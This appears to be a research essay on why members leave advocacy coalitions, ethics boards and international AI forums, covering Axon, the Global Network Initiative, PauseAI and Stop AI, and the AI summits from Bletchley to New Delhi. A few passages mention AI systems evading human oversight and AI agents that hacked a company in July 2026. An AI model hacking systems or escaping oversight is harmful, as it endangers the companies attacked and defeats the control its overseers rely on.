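The members' earlier conduct also suggests that the dispute over Axon's June 2022 proposal led them to leave. They had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before. They had also won some arguments, since Axon kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. The new proposal was far bigger than those they had put up with, while their views on surveillance had not changed.

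Axon paused its Taser drone project as nine members of its ethics board resigned. Smith had argued that the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The company later set up a new advisory council, and in 2023 it bought a maker of military drones. The resignations stopped the plan, at least for a time, but the nine could no longer see what Axon was preparing next, and they had considered that access one of the main benefits of serving.

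### The Global Network Initiative

The EFF left the Global Network Initiative in 2013, an older case with a different kind of cause. Companies, human rights groups, investors and academics had founded the initiative in 2008, after Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities data that helped convict a journalist and Google censored its Chinese search engine. Member companies promised to protect users' privacy and free expression when governments made demands, and to let independent assessors check their conduct.

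In 2013, leaked documents showed how far the US National Security Agency had reached into internet companies' systems. The companies could not legally discuss the secret orders they had received. The EFF (2013) wrote in its resignation letter that it could therefore no longer sign joint statements that relied on shared knowledge of companies' security. It doubted that even independent audits would uncover what governments did secretly, and said it would not feel comfortable taking part until the United States seriously reformed its surveillance.

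The EFF and the companies disagreed little about policy, and the companies had not insulted or outvoted it. The EFF acknowledged that the initiative's companies wanted permission to be more open. Three weeks later, the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Applauds Tech Company Letter on Surveillance Reforms* (2013) endorsed a call by the initiative's members and others for Congress to rein in surveillance. An outside event had destroyed the confidence that made membership worthwhile. The EFF had also long doubted that such groups could speak promptly and firmly enough, but it had stayed for five years despite those doubts.

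The EFF supported other groups' wish to stay, and its departure did not clearly cause any of the later ones. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explained its exit in *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016). It objected to an agreement to admit seven telecom companies, first as observers and later as members, because it had asked the initiative to settle its mission before setting the terms of their admission. It also argued that the board had retreated from checking whether companies met the standards, and that a budget well under $1 million was too small for the work. Human Rights in China, a founding member, left that July and stressed the need for real compliance (HRIC, 2016). The initiative survived all three exits, which shared a concern with accountability. However, the first two were more than two years apart, and the center had joined only in 2013.

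### Who holds power in mixed bodies

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 international initiatives in which companies and civil society groups set standards together, from palm oil certification to the Global Network Initiative. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began at Harvard Law School, concluded that these bodies entrench corporate power and prevent civil society from acting as "an agent of change". It described how this happens:

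- Civil society groups need a majority or consensus for any major reform, so they have to win over some of the companies it would restrain.
- They have less money and staff for long technical negotiations, and members who oppose a reform can exhaust them by delaying it.
- They differ among themselves and must first agree on a common position.
- The people whose rights are at stake, such as farm workers, have seats on only 13 percent of governing bodies and a majority on none.

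MSI Integrity also reported that a number of civil society groups had withdrawn over inaction, ineffectiveness and the resources membership took. Access Now made much the same complaints in its letter three months later. The Partnership on AI was not among the 40 initiatives MSI Integrity studied, because it convenes members and publishes guidance but does not enforce a binding standard. MSI Integrity praised bodies with mixed membership as places to learn and build trust, which is closer to what the Partnership does.

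ISEAL, the membership body for organisations that run sustainability standards, defended its members in its *Response to MSI Integrity report*. It agreed that standards could not replace regulation but said the report should have distinguished more clearly between initiatives. It cited more than 700 studies of their effects and claimed benefits such as higher profits for smallholders and the conservation of tree cover. It also warned that companies were increasingly designing standards on their own, with less oversight.

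In *Rethinking MSIs*, a post for Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, Global Network Initiative co-founder Bennett Freeman argued that the founders had meant only to fill gaps until governments acted. He conceded that the public thought the initiative defended privacy in general, although it covered only companies' responses to government demands.

Both defenders have a stake in these bodies, but they and their critics disagree less than the study's title suggests. ISEAL accepted that standards alone can do only a limited amount for human rights. The study's account of power is based on more than 1,500 pages of rules and interviews with hundreds of people, and neither defender seriously disputed it in reply. Its verdict that the experiment "has failed" is less secure, because only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect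 in the previous five years. The effects of most of them are therefore unknown.

### Protest or resignation

| Question | Access Now, 2020 | Baidu, 2020 | Google's council, 2019 | Axon's board, 2022 | EFF, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who left or refused? | One rights group | One company | One member; staff opposed another | Nine of 12 or 13 members | One founding member |
| How far had they diverged? | Far from the companies, but close to groups that stayed | Unknown | Far, between James and the petitioners | Somewhat, over surveillance | Little on policy |
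| What was the trigger? | No single decision | Costs or US–China tension | James's appointment | The drone announcement | Leaks about secret surveillance |
| What reason did they give? | Little influence on companies | Cost | Wrong forum (Acquisti); James's views (staff) | Lost faith in Axon | Could not vouch for joint statements |
| Who followed? | Nobody at once | Nobody at once | Nobody, as Google closed it | The nine left together | Two members in 2016, for partly different reasons |
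| What became of the body? | It grew | It grew | It dissolved before meeting | Axon replaced it | It survived |

Advisers can't make a company do anything, so their influence comes from persuasion and from the embarrassment they could cause by leaving. In terms of exit and voice, an adviser who resigns gives up the threat that made their voice effective. Axon's advisers therefore had good reason to resign only over something large. They seem to have been unable to accept losing without a hearing, which also made clergy in the Church of England more inclined to leave. A company that wants to keep its advisers might do better to honour a duty to consult them than to follow their advice more often.

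A department's or company's departure does more damage when it takes funding with it. Only companies pay dues to the Partnership on AI, so it lost income when Baidu left but not when Access Now did. A non-profit can threaten to withdraw the credibility it lends, but one of more than 100 partners supplies only a small part of that credibility, and its share shrinks as the membership grows. Members have more leverage if they resign together, since nine resignations can remove most of a 12-person board at once, but joint resignation is hard to organise among groups that want different things from membership.

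Members of the Partnership on AI do not vote on its texts, so they cannot abstain to withhold their names from one, which would be a milder step than resigning. VentureBeat reported that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper. A member that wants to dissent publicly has to do so elsewhere or resign. Published dissents might have kept Access Now in the Partnership, though they would not have answered its complaint that companies ignored the Partnership's work. A vote alone might not have helped much either, since MSI Integrity found that civil society groups usually needed corporate support to win one.

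The ACLU stayed in the same partnership as the companies that sold facial recognition while it campaigned in its own name for bans on the technology. It was still a partner in 2025.

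## Splits among campaigners for AI safety, 2023–2026

Campaigners outside AI companies disagree most about which harms to tackle first. Some start with harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud and the exploitation of workers. Others prioritize the risk that far more capable systems will cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Researchers often call work on present harms "AI ethics" and reserve "AI safety" for work on catastrophic risk, although both camps want to make AI safer.

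### The pause letter and the reply

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. They included Elon Musk, who later founded his own AI company.

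Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces the petition's main argument that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The larger the potential effects, the more confident the petition says developers should be. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important at some point, and the signatories thought that point had come.

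The main argument for putting catastrophe first is that nobody could undo it, whereas a government can compensate people whom an unfair algorithm refused a loan. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said in an interview quoted in *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026) that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". The argument can hold even if extinction is unlikely, because a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people amounts, on average, to 80 million deaths. But it depends heavily on that probability, which nobody knows how to measure.

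The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, published a reply within days through the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR (2023). They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as making AI-generated media identifiable, and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not decide society's future. But they objected to the letter's focus on speculation about powerful digital minds, which they said exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for them. They said those companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their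 products did, and they wanted the people most affected to have a say.

Researchers can find and count the victims of present harms. Silva cites a health algorithm, already in use, that referred too few Black patients for care. A regulator can fix a fault like this and check whether the fix worked, which is much harder with a disaster that has never happened. Disclosure and liability would also give companies a reason to be careful about larger risks, whereas a six-month pause would have left the same companies in charge when it ended.

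Some of the critics also distrusted the institute's motives. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor. She also pointed out that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, which would make a pause harder to enforce.

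The critics think the two camps cannot simply work on different problems, because money, talent and attention are limited. In their view, work on speculative risks postpones justice for people whom AI is harming now. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They also describe a complaint from the other direction, that ethics researchers' calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for engineers to act on.

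Silva's evidence for the distraction argument comes from 69,290 papers at ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of all papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. But the yearly number of papers almost tripled over the same period, so safety may have grown by attracting new people rather than taking them from ethics. Silva also found that 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Much of this gap comes from the definitions, because a paper counted as ethics if its main subject was harm to people and groups.

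The frontier developers' safety frameworks are better evidence that the choice of priority matters. They set out which dangers require a company to act, and most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not discrimination. Silva names only two exceptions, NVIDIA's and Cohere's.

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had never belonged to a coalition with the institute, so this dispute was not a fracture, however bitter it became.

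In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, joined more than 350 others in signing a statement shorter than the pause letter (Goudarzi, 2023). Its single sentence ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but did not call for a halt to any work. One signatory of the pause letter, commenting on *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, thought this simplicity made it easier to build a broad coalition. The statement could do little to win over people who objected to the focus on extinction.

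### How separate the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research by looking at who writes papers with whom. They used 216 keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 relevant papers from 102,329 at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled a paper "safety" if all its keywords came from the safety list, "ethics" if they all came from the ethics list, and "mixed" otherwise. They labelled authors the same way, based on all their papers. The co-author network included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

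Of all ties, 83.1 percent stayed within a camp. About 46.9 percent joined two safety authors, 36.2 percent joined two ethics authors, and 16.9 percent crossed the divide. Of the ties involving a safety author, 73.5 percent were with another safety author, and of those involving an ethics author, 68.2 percent were with another ethics author. If these authors had chosen partners without regard to camp, only about half of the ties would have stayed within one.

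These three percentages are consistent only if the count excludes authors with a mixed record, who make up 51 percent of the network. The specialists rarely cross over, but about half of the regular authors are not specialists by the study's measure. The study counts a paper as mixed if it contains a single keyword from the other list, so probably fewer than half of the regular authors work seriously on both subjects.

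Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the camps depends on very few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest routes between a safety author and an ethics author. But when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent. Most of this concentration comes from a few prolific authors who would be central however the network was divided.

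Researchers who share few papers are not necessarily hostile to each other, since specialists in most subjects write mainly with one another. The study has no comparison with other groups, such as researchers on vision and on language. Like the friendships in the karate club, the network suggests where a coalition of these researchers would divide, but not whether it would.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

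Stop AI broke away from PauseAI, though both groups put catastrophic risk first. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023 to campaign for a halt to the most dangerous AI development. Holly Elmore leads a separate American organisation, PauseAI US. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI did not allow. They founded Stop AI in 2024.

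In *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Elmore said of Stop AI's founders, "I kicked them out," and explained that they had pushed for illegal civil disobedience. PauseAI gives the same reason in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. The guide also reports that police arrested Reichstadter and two other protesters in February 2025 after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. This account comes mainly from PauseAI's side, but Stop AI's later conduct fits it.

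The disagreement was about tactics, which supports the suggestion from research on #MeToo that people who share an aim can still split over how to pursue it. It also looks more like divergence than a single dispute, because PauseAI's rule and the two men's wish to break it were both settled, and none of the accounts mentions a particular protest that forced the issue.

Stop AI then had its own dispute over how radical its tactics should be. Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during an internal dispute in which he allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers reported to police that he had threatened to murder people at its offices. He disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders, Kirchner and Reichstadter, in 2025, while UnHerd writes that Reichstadter left that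 August amid internal disputes.

In April 2026 a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home. He had posted on the online forums of PauseAI and Stop AI, but both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. PauseAI had long banned violence and lawbreaking, but reporters asked Elmore about him while she was preparing a peaceful demonstration in Washington. A commenter on *Existential AI Safety Needs an Effective Social Movement* had argued that PauseAI and PauseAI US would share a reputation whatever their legal status, because their names were so similar. PauseAI and Stop AI seem to share one too. Expelling a member ends a campaign's responsibility for what that person does, but the public may not notice the expulsion.

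Both groups survived. That April, PauseAI US was still lobbying Congress, and Stop AI, which had five co-leaders, was protesting outside AI companies in San Francisco.

### Broad alliances and what they leave out

The Future of Life Institute has since organised statements for a much wider range of signatories. Its October 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists and the public are satisfied. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) lists Prince Harry, the conservative activist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice among the signatories. The statement does not specify who would enforce the ban and takes no position on AI already in use. People who disagree about regulating chatbots or creating a new international agency can therefore all support it.

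The institute began work on the Pro-Human AI Declaration with a private meeting. About 90 people gathered at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026 without knowing who else was coming, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relays reporting by The Verge. The organisers left out the AI industry because they thought its influence had dominated earlier meetings. This excluded the parties that probably had the most reason to object, but it also meant that nobody at the meeting could slow AI down just by agreeing to do so.

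The declaration of March 2026 has 34 principles, which cover both present harms and the risks of superintelligence. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes a guaranteed off-switch and a halt to the race for superintelligence, as well as labels for AI-generated content, safety tests to protect users' mental health and criminal penalties for some executives. One of the declaration's five themes is avoiding the concentration of power, which Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had listed among the present harms that the pause letter ignored. Supporters don't have to rank the principles, so a church worried about children and a researcher worried about extinction can both back the declaration without agreeing on which concern comes first.

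The Pro-Human AI Coalition asks for less than a pause or a ban on superintelligence. It wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Besides its work on policy and messages, it plans to design its own AI systems, encourage demand for better products and work with countries other than the United States and China. None of its five streams of work is devoted to a pause or a ban, so an organisation can join without taking a side on either.

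More than 60 online creators launched Team Human on 3 October 2026 with one demand, a global slowdown in AI development through international agreements. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* proposes that governments track the specialised chips used to train AI and set up a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The campaign doesn't specify how much development should slow or for how long. Its signatories have very different reasons for wanting a slowdown. One creator mentions the environment, another misinformation, and a third the AI agents that hacked a company in July 2026. The campaign also cites "Pacing the Frontier", the AI employees' letter, but Shivam points out in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that the letter doesn't call for a pause.

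No defections were reported in coverage of these launches, but this is weak evidence of unity. Team Human was only days old, and people who have only signed a statement have little occasion to leave. The efforts are also less independent than they look. The Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter, organised the superintelligence statement and the declaration, and is PauseAI's largest single funder. One of its co-founders is also a founder of the coalition. If the institute ran short of money or changed direction, several of these efforts could suffer at once.

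### A sponsor that members did not know about

In early 2026, child-safety groups in California had to decide whether to support a ballot measure backed by OpenAI. OpenAI's lobbyists had fought a bill co-sponsored by Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and the two had proposed rival ballot measures. On 9 January, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that they had combined their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would make companies check users' ages and stop chatbots from fostering emotional dependency in children.

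Other groups openly opposed the ballot measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure because its protections were too narrow and it would limit families' ability to sue. By then the sponsors had put the measure on hold and turned to the state legislature. A new body, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, was asking child-safety groups to endorse a list of policy priorities.

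Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* relays a San Francisco Standard report that people involved in the new coalition were blindsided to learn that OpenAI was secretly funding it. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company pledged $10 million to promote the act. The number of members who left is less certain. Mysterium VPN, a software company that summarised the Standard's report, says that two of the 14 listed members left and that a third learned of the connection to OpenAI only when the newspaper called.

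OpenAI's support for the act had been public since January, but the recruits did not know that the company was funding the coalition seeking their support. The priorities they had endorsed did not change when they found out, so the dispute appears to be only about the undisclosed funding. But if these groups would have refused an open invitation from OpenAI, their distrust of the company already made a refusal likely, and the secrecy only delayed it.

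| Question | PauseAI, 2024 | Stop AI, 2025 | Child-safety coalition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who left or refused? | Stop AI's two future founders | Both founders | Reportedly two of 14 listed members |
| How far had they diverged? | Far on tactics, little on aims | Reportedly far on nonviolence in Kirchner's case; unclear in Reichstadter's | Little on the stated priorities; unknown on working with OpenAI |
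| What was the trigger? | No single event known | Internal disputes, including an alleged assault | Learning that OpenAI paid for the coalition |
| What reason did they give? | PauseAI barred illegal protest | Stop AI stresses its commitment to nonviolence | OpenAI's undisclosed role |
| Who followed? | Some activists joined the new group | Nobody known | Nobody known |
| What became of the body? | It survived | It survived under new leaders | Unclear; OpenAI went on to back a state bill |

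In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote to California's governor under its own name to support that bill, Senate Bill 1119, which covers children's safety and companion chatbots. Team Human has been more open about its backing. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, publicly supports the campaign and will deliver its signatures to legislators, so creators who object to the center can decline before they lend their names. Diario TI reports that the creators were not paid to join, but that the center separately sponsors some videos about AI safety, which must be labelled as sponsored.

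## Government forums on AI, 2023–2026

Campaigners for AI safety mostly want governments to act, and governments have discussed AI at four international summits since 2023. Each summit produced at least one joint text that countries could sign or ignore. None of the texts was a treaty, so these forums fracture when countries decline to sign, or when the hosts weaken a text to attract more signatures.

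| Summit and text | Signatories | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024, leaders' declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul, May 2024, ministers' statement | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
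| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Signed | Signed | Signed |

### From Bletchley to Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first summit at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people deliberately misuse them or lose control of them. The signatories agreed to build a shared understanding of these risks and to develop policies based on them, while accepting that national approaches might differ.

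The Bletchley summit had a smaller group within it from the start, although China's presence made the declaration look like a global consensus. On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

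Ministers from a wider group of countries then signed a more detailed text, reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (MLex, 2024). Brazil and Ireland, which like China had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the Seoul list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. China, a leading AI power, thus declined a summit text almost nine months before the better-known refusals in Paris.

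### How the subject changed

The hosts renamed the "safety" summit an "action" summit in Paris and an "impact" summit in New Delhi, and the summit texts also changed.

| Text | Dangers it names | What the signatories agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Study the risks together and develop policies to match |
| Seoul, ministers | Help with chemical or biological weapons; systems that evade human oversight | Work on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |
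| Paris | Harm to the reliability of information; unequal access; effects on jobs and energy use | Launch a platform for public-interest AI and observatories on jobs |
| New Delhi | Unspecified "security aspects"; demand for energy and natural resources | Take note of voluntary guidelines, tools and networks |

The early texts covered more than catastrophe. The Bletchley signatories also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights, and the leaders in Seoul called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". The Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) still includes "safe" in a list of qualities that AI should have. The signatories praised the first two summits but did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control.

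In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the change because they thought the Paris text reflected common concerns about work, human rights and sustainability better than talk of existential threats did. Countries without frontier developers also have good reason to care more about access to AI than about testing models they don't build. A forum that admits many more countries will naturally take on more of these concerns.

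However, the summits also dropped a task that governments had set themselves. In Seoul, ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and no plan to keep looking for them. This is better evidence of hollowing out than the summits' new names, because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of which aims matter most.

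### Two refusals in Paris

The Paris summit drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with about 100 people at the first summit at Bletchley, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. The larger size made consensus harder but suited France's other purpose of attracting investment. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion.

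CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs that signed the statement. The Canadian list has 60 names, Climate Action reported 63 and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64, perhaps because some governments signed later than others. Six of the 28 Bletchley countries are missing from the Canadian list: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. It is unclear whether the last four refused or just didn't sign in time.

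In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security. The government agreed with much of the rest, and signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

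Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately give a reason. According to CSIS, it reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on working through international bodies and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. So Britain wanted more about global governance, while the United States thought the text already emphasized international cooperation too much.

Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit is the best guide to American policy at the time. He said that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and criticised European rules on online content and data protection. He left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave her reply. Tasioulas and colleagues identify four arguments in his speech besides the appeal to American interests:

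- Large companies ask for safety rules that would keep out smaller competitors.
- AI should be free of ideological bias and should not help governments censor people.
- AI should make workers more productive and better paid instead of replacing them.
- AI needs far more energy, so governments should not hold back supply.

The first and third arguments are close to the Paris statement, whose signatories also wanted to avoid market concentration and make AI good for workers. Tasioulas and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would follow through on either, since both would need strong competition policy and labour protections. They also object that a country that puts its own interests first should let other countries set their own rules on speech. The fourth argument conflicts more directly with the statement, which made environmental sustainability a priority.

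Vance also agreed with his hosts more than the walkout suggested. President Emmanuel Macron and von der Leyen both spoke about investment and opportunity, and CSIS thinks the Americans agreed with Macron's move away from rights and risks. The quarrel was more about who should set limits on AI than about whether to build it quickly. Still, the democracies left Paris without a joint position on regulation, which Tasioulas and colleagues consider the summit's main failure.

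The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that organised the 2023 pause letter, urged governments not to sign the statement for a different reason: it was too vague and unambitious. A government's decision not to sign is therefore poor evidence of what it wants, unless it gives a reason.

### What New Delhi reveals about Paris

A year later, both countries signed. The American signature surprised some observers, because Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, had told the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In the same speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He welcomed the summits' move from safety to action and then impact, but suspected that the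 change was mostly cosmetic. Common Dreams took the speech to mean that the United States would apparently not sign.

The declaration came out the next day. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories, including the United States and China. NeGD, an Indian government agency, later announced further signatories in *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, and the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries. India's technology minister had told reporters on the Friday that there was already a huge consensus and that he was just trying to maximise the number of signatories.

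The wording of the New Delhi declaration made it easy to endorse. The text uses "voluntary" ten times and never uses the words "safety", "governance" or "human rights". Its signatories mostly "take note" of projects that nobody has to join. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye did not.

Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* considers the American endorsement notable after the refusal in Paris. American policy had hardly changed in the year between the two summits, but the text had changed a great deal. The new version dropped the support for UN bodies and the references to inclusivity and diversity that the United States reportedly disliked, and it added a reference to national sovereignty. This fits the divergence explanation well, since the forum had moved towards the American position.

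The American divergence was recent, however. The United States had cooperated under President Joe Biden, signing at Bletchley and Seoul, and Donald Trump took office only three weeks before the Paris summit. No years of growing dissent preceded the break, which resulted from an election, as the country's exits from UNESCO did.

Britain's signature in New Delhi counts against reading its refusal in Paris as a dispute over drafting. The government had objected to how the Paris text handled global governance and national security, two faults that better wording could have fixed. The New Delhi text has nothing on global governance and does not mention national security, so it was worse on both counts. Either those faults did not decide the refusal in 2025, or the government had stopped caring about them by 2026.

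Tasioulas and colleagues attribute the British refusal to a wish to stay close to the United States and an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington. Britain and the United States made the same choice on all five texts, but this is weak evidence that Britain followed, because most other countries at the summits also signed the texts that those two signed. Britain may have been willing to abstain only if a powerful ally did so first. In that case, its general policy and the drafting would not be enough to explain its refusal without the American one.

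The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris statement, but for different reasons. The new American government was following its general policy and would probably have rejected nearly any statement in the Bletchley tradition. Britain's decision seems to have depended much more on the circumstances of that week. A researcher who only counted abstentions could treat the two as equal evidence for whichever explanation they preferred.

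### The network of AI safety institutes

Summits meet about once a year, so governments needed permanent bodies to study the risks. Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and develop methods for testing them, and other countries followed. In Seoul, the eleven governments that signed the leaders' declaration announced a "shared ambition" to link these institutes in an international network. Japan and Singapore were among the countries that had already founded one, according to a UK government press release, and South Korea promised its own. The Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* describes plans for the network's first meeting in San Francisco, which took place in November 2024.

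Two national institutes and the international network then dropped the word "safety" from their names. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The Seoul agreement makes it possible to check whether the network's work shrank along with its name. The governments said their cooperation might include:

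- sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks;
- monitoring the harm that AI causes and safety incidents;
- exchanging tests or designing them together;
- promoting international standards.

The third item clearly survives. The members reached their preliminary consensus on automated evaluations at the meeting where they changed the name, and they met again in Seoul in 2026. The new name also fits much of their original plan, since the 2024 agreement was about advancing the *science* of AI safety. Monitoring harm and incidents fits the new name less well, and the governments agreed only that they "may" do it, so the network could quietly drop this task without breaking the agreement.

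The new name may also have kept the United States in the network. An administration that tells other governments to stop focusing on safety would find it awkward to belong to a network of safety institutes, and the network would lose much of its value without the country where most leading developers are based. No public evidence shows that the Americans demanded the change, but if they did, dropping the word "safety" hurt the network less than their departure would have.

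Adaptation therefore seems the better description of the network so far. A safety test can be just as strict under a different name. The greater risk is that nobody uses the results. In 2024 the summits were supposed to decide which levels of risk were too severe, with the institutes helping to measure them. The institutes still measure risk, but the summits no longer discuss where the limit should be.

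The International AI Safety Report kept its name, though some other initiatives from the early summits did not. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio coordinated the report, for which more than 100 contributors reviewed the evidence on AI capabilities and risks. It came out a week before the Paris summit. Ministers in Seoul had looked forward to its publication, but the Paris signatories did not mention it in their statement. The political forum for the experts' work had weakened, although CSIS observed that specialists already committed to safety still discussed it at side events.

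### Military AI, the United Nations and a channel between two powers

The AI summits have mostly left out military uses, which governments discuss at separate summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration of 20 principles, according to Reuters. The United States and China, though rivals, both declined, which suggests that each was protecting its own freedom to use AI in war. Britain signed, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply follow the United States.

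The United Nations has two newer bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is to assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) traces both to the Global Digital Compact of 2024 and a later resolution of the UN General Assembly. The signatories in Paris reaffirmed their commitment to create both. According to TheNigeriaLawyer, UN secretary-general António Guterres announced on 20 February 2026 that the panel had been formed. The first Global Dialogue took place that July.

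The United States is openly hostile to this approach. On the day of Guterres's announcement, Kratsios named the Global Dialogue as an example of a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear". The New Delhi declaration, which the United States signed, mentions neither UN body. The General Assembly can decide by majority vote, so the United States can't block a panel or a dialogue by itself. But it can refuse to cooperate with them, and its companies are the ones they most need to understand.

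Kratsios offered governments an alternative to global rules. They could buy American chips and models and run them within their own borders, with loans from American agencies and help from technical volunteers. He hoped this would lead to bilateral diplomacy. In Hirschman's terms, the United States has an attractive exit option, since it can make these deals with one country at a time without conceding anything to a larger group.

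The United States has also begun to deal directly with China. After a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, it announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, according to Reuters and *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026).

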